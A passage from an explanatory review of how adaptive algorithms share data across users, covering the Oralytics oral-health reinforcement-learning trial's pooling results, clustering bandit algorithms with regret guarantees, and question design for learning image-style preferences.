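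| Common effects, stable habits | 103.7 | 107.6 | 109.0 |
| Common effects, habits change over time | 105.6 | 109.5 | 111.2 |

Pooling all 72 users gave the best result in every setting, even when messages affected people differently. Between 60% and 73% of the gain came from pooling four users instead of one. The further gain from pooling all 72 was about 1.5 seconds, roughly twice its standard error.

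The study clustered users by when they joined, according to the main text, or at random, according to an appendix. Because the simulation drew its users at random, either method would mix different kinds of people. The study therefore tested how much data to share, but not whether segments of similar people would help, and it did not test a hierarchical prior.

The benefit of pooling also depended on the model. A more complex model, which treated missed sessions separately, gained only about 1 second from pooling all users. Trella and colleagues suggest that it had too many parameters to learn from so little data. But that doesn't explain why it beat the linear model by 3 to 4 seconds without pooling.

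To see how the worst-off users fared, the researchers looked at the 25th percentile of users' average brushing times, which rose by 4 to 7 seconds with complete pooling. That percentile shows how pooling affects people who brush little, but they aren't necessarily the people who respond unusually to messages. The third check would have sorted the simulated users by how far their response to messages was from the average. The researchers acknowledge that separate models should do best when people differ greatly and supply enough data, and that their simulations may not have included such a case.

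### What happened in the trial

The Oralytics team chose complete pooling for its trial. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes building a prior with the help of a nine-person pilot to handle cold start. The algorithm was to rely on that prior until its first weekly update after the fifteenth participant had started.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. The participants shared one model, but it took account of the time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and use of the app, so two people in different situations could receive different treatment at the same moment.

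An engineering fault spoiled seven people's data, so the researchers built a new simulation from the other 72. Brushing scores, which subtract time spent pressing too hard, averaged 69.72 seconds with complete pooling and 69.38 with separate models. At the 25th percentile, the scores were 43.05 and 43.02. The difference in averages is several times its standard error but only a third of a second.

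In simulations by Trella and colleagues, pooling made almost no difference to the average or to people who brushed little. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. The comparison relies on simulations because no participant in the real trial had a separate model.

The pooled algorithm learned something about when to send messages. The researchers compared its estimates with simulations in which messages had no effect in a given situation, and found good evidence that a message helped in the evening when someone had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. An apparent benefit in a similar morning situation was probably due to chance.

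*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes technical faults in Oralytics and a second trial, MiWaves. On the first day of MiWaves, an outdated list of participants caused the algorithm to give one person the decision meant for another. The team fixed the fault within a day. Mistakes like this matter more when each person has their own model.

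A follow-up trial of Oralytics with 230 people was scheduled to run from January 2026 to September 2027, according to Tundra Space's trial listing, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. It compares people who receive the app's coaching with people who don't, so it won't show whether pooling was the right choice.

### Algorithms that adapt to how similar people are

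Some algorithms decide how much to borrow from other users' data as they run. In *Adaptive Clustering and Personalization in Multi-Agent Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Sankararaman and Ramchandran (2022) study a program that repeatedly recommends items and receives a noisy numerical rating from each user. They measure its regret, the total reward a user loses when the program does not recommend that user's best item.

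Their first algorithm looks for segments:

1. It learns each user's preferences separately for a while.
2. It links users whose estimates are closer than a threshold and puts everyone connected by a chain of links in one segment. It combines groups below a minimum size into a single leftover segment.
3. It gives everyone in a segment the same recommendations and learns from their average response.

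The algorithm repeats these steps in phases, each twice as long as the last, and lowers the minimum size each time. The designer doesn't have to specify the number of segments or how far apart they are. If a segment is clearly separate from the others, its members' regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of users, so quadrupling the users halves the regret. Detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as much separate learning.

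People in small groups wait longest to benefit. In phase j, a group must contain at least 1/j² of all users to form its own segment. A group with 1% of users first qualifies in the tenth phase, after about 1,000 recommendations to each user. Until then, the algorithm may combine it with other small groups that have quite different tastes.

The second algorithm assumes that people are similar but not identical. If it will make T recommendations to each user, it gives everyone the same recommendations for the first √T rounds and estimates the average preference from their responses. It then subtracts an average user's estimated reward from each person's ratings and learns only how that person differs from the average.

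The main part of a user's regret is at most proportional to ε√(dT), where ε is the user's distance from the average preference and d is the number of features. For someone close to the average, this is much lower than the limit for separate learning, which is proportional to √(dT). For someone far away, the algorithm does no worse than separate learning in the sense that the two limits grow at the same rate. This comparison leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so an unusual user could still have somewhat more regret than with a separate model.

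The guarantees assume that:

- ratings are a weighted sum of an item's features plus random noise
- preferences don't change
- new items vary randomly in every feature and do not depend on earlier recommendations
- every user gives a rating in every round.

The first algorithm's theory also assumes that people in the same segment have identical preferences. The second algorithm's theorem requires runs of about 200 billion recommendations per user when there are ten features and the error probability is set to 0.05.

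In simulations, the second algorithm had much lower regret than separate learning when users were alike and about the same regret when they were very different. On real data from 1,892 users of the music service Last.FM, neither the segment algorithm nor an earlier competing algorithm performed well, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to sparse data. They suggest that future work combine the two approaches by first finding segments and then learning how each person differs from their segment.

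### Asking questions that reduce the need to borrow

A designer can also make each answer more informative. The earlier formula for the error variance s applies to options that differ by one unit of an attribute. If they differ by x units, s is 1 / (p(1 − p)x²), where p is again the probability of choosing the first option.

For someone close to indifferent, comparing options that differ by 2 units instead of 1 cuts s from 4 to 1. In the 90/10 population, the prior would then count for as much as 4 answers instead of 16. For a minority member with a weight of −1, the prior would count for about 10 answers instead of 20. The gain is smaller because this person's choice between very different options is easier to predict, so each answer gives less information.

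*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to pictures made by an image generator. The user repeatedly picks a favourite from four images, and the program learns a weight for each of 768 features. Before the first answer, it assumes the user is equally likely to pick any of the four. It then plans questions whose images differ in ways that reveal as much as possible about the weights. Planning took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the method needed no data from other users.

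In a test of the method, GPT-4.1-mini played users who each preferred one of ten styles. After 50 rounds of six choices, the program correctly predicted 60.4% of held-out choices with planned questions and 51.1% with random ones. Guessing would score 25%. With planned questions, accuracy stayed near 60% even with ten rounds, while random questions did worse with less data.

The gain varied widely between styles. Planned questions raised accuracy from 52.8% to 81.1% for cyberpunk images but lowered it from 67.8% to 45.0% for forests, and also lowered it for landscapes and noir. The average gain of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 5 points across styles, so chance could explain it. The researchers also tested each method on its own held-out rounds, so the test questions differed. Planned questions may have been easier to predict because their images differed more.

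Even ten rounds require 60 choices, more than most people would make. The experiment also didn't include a prior learned from other users, so it doesn't show whether good questions can replace one. In Houlsby and colleagues' sushi experiment, combining good questions with shared data worked better than either alone.
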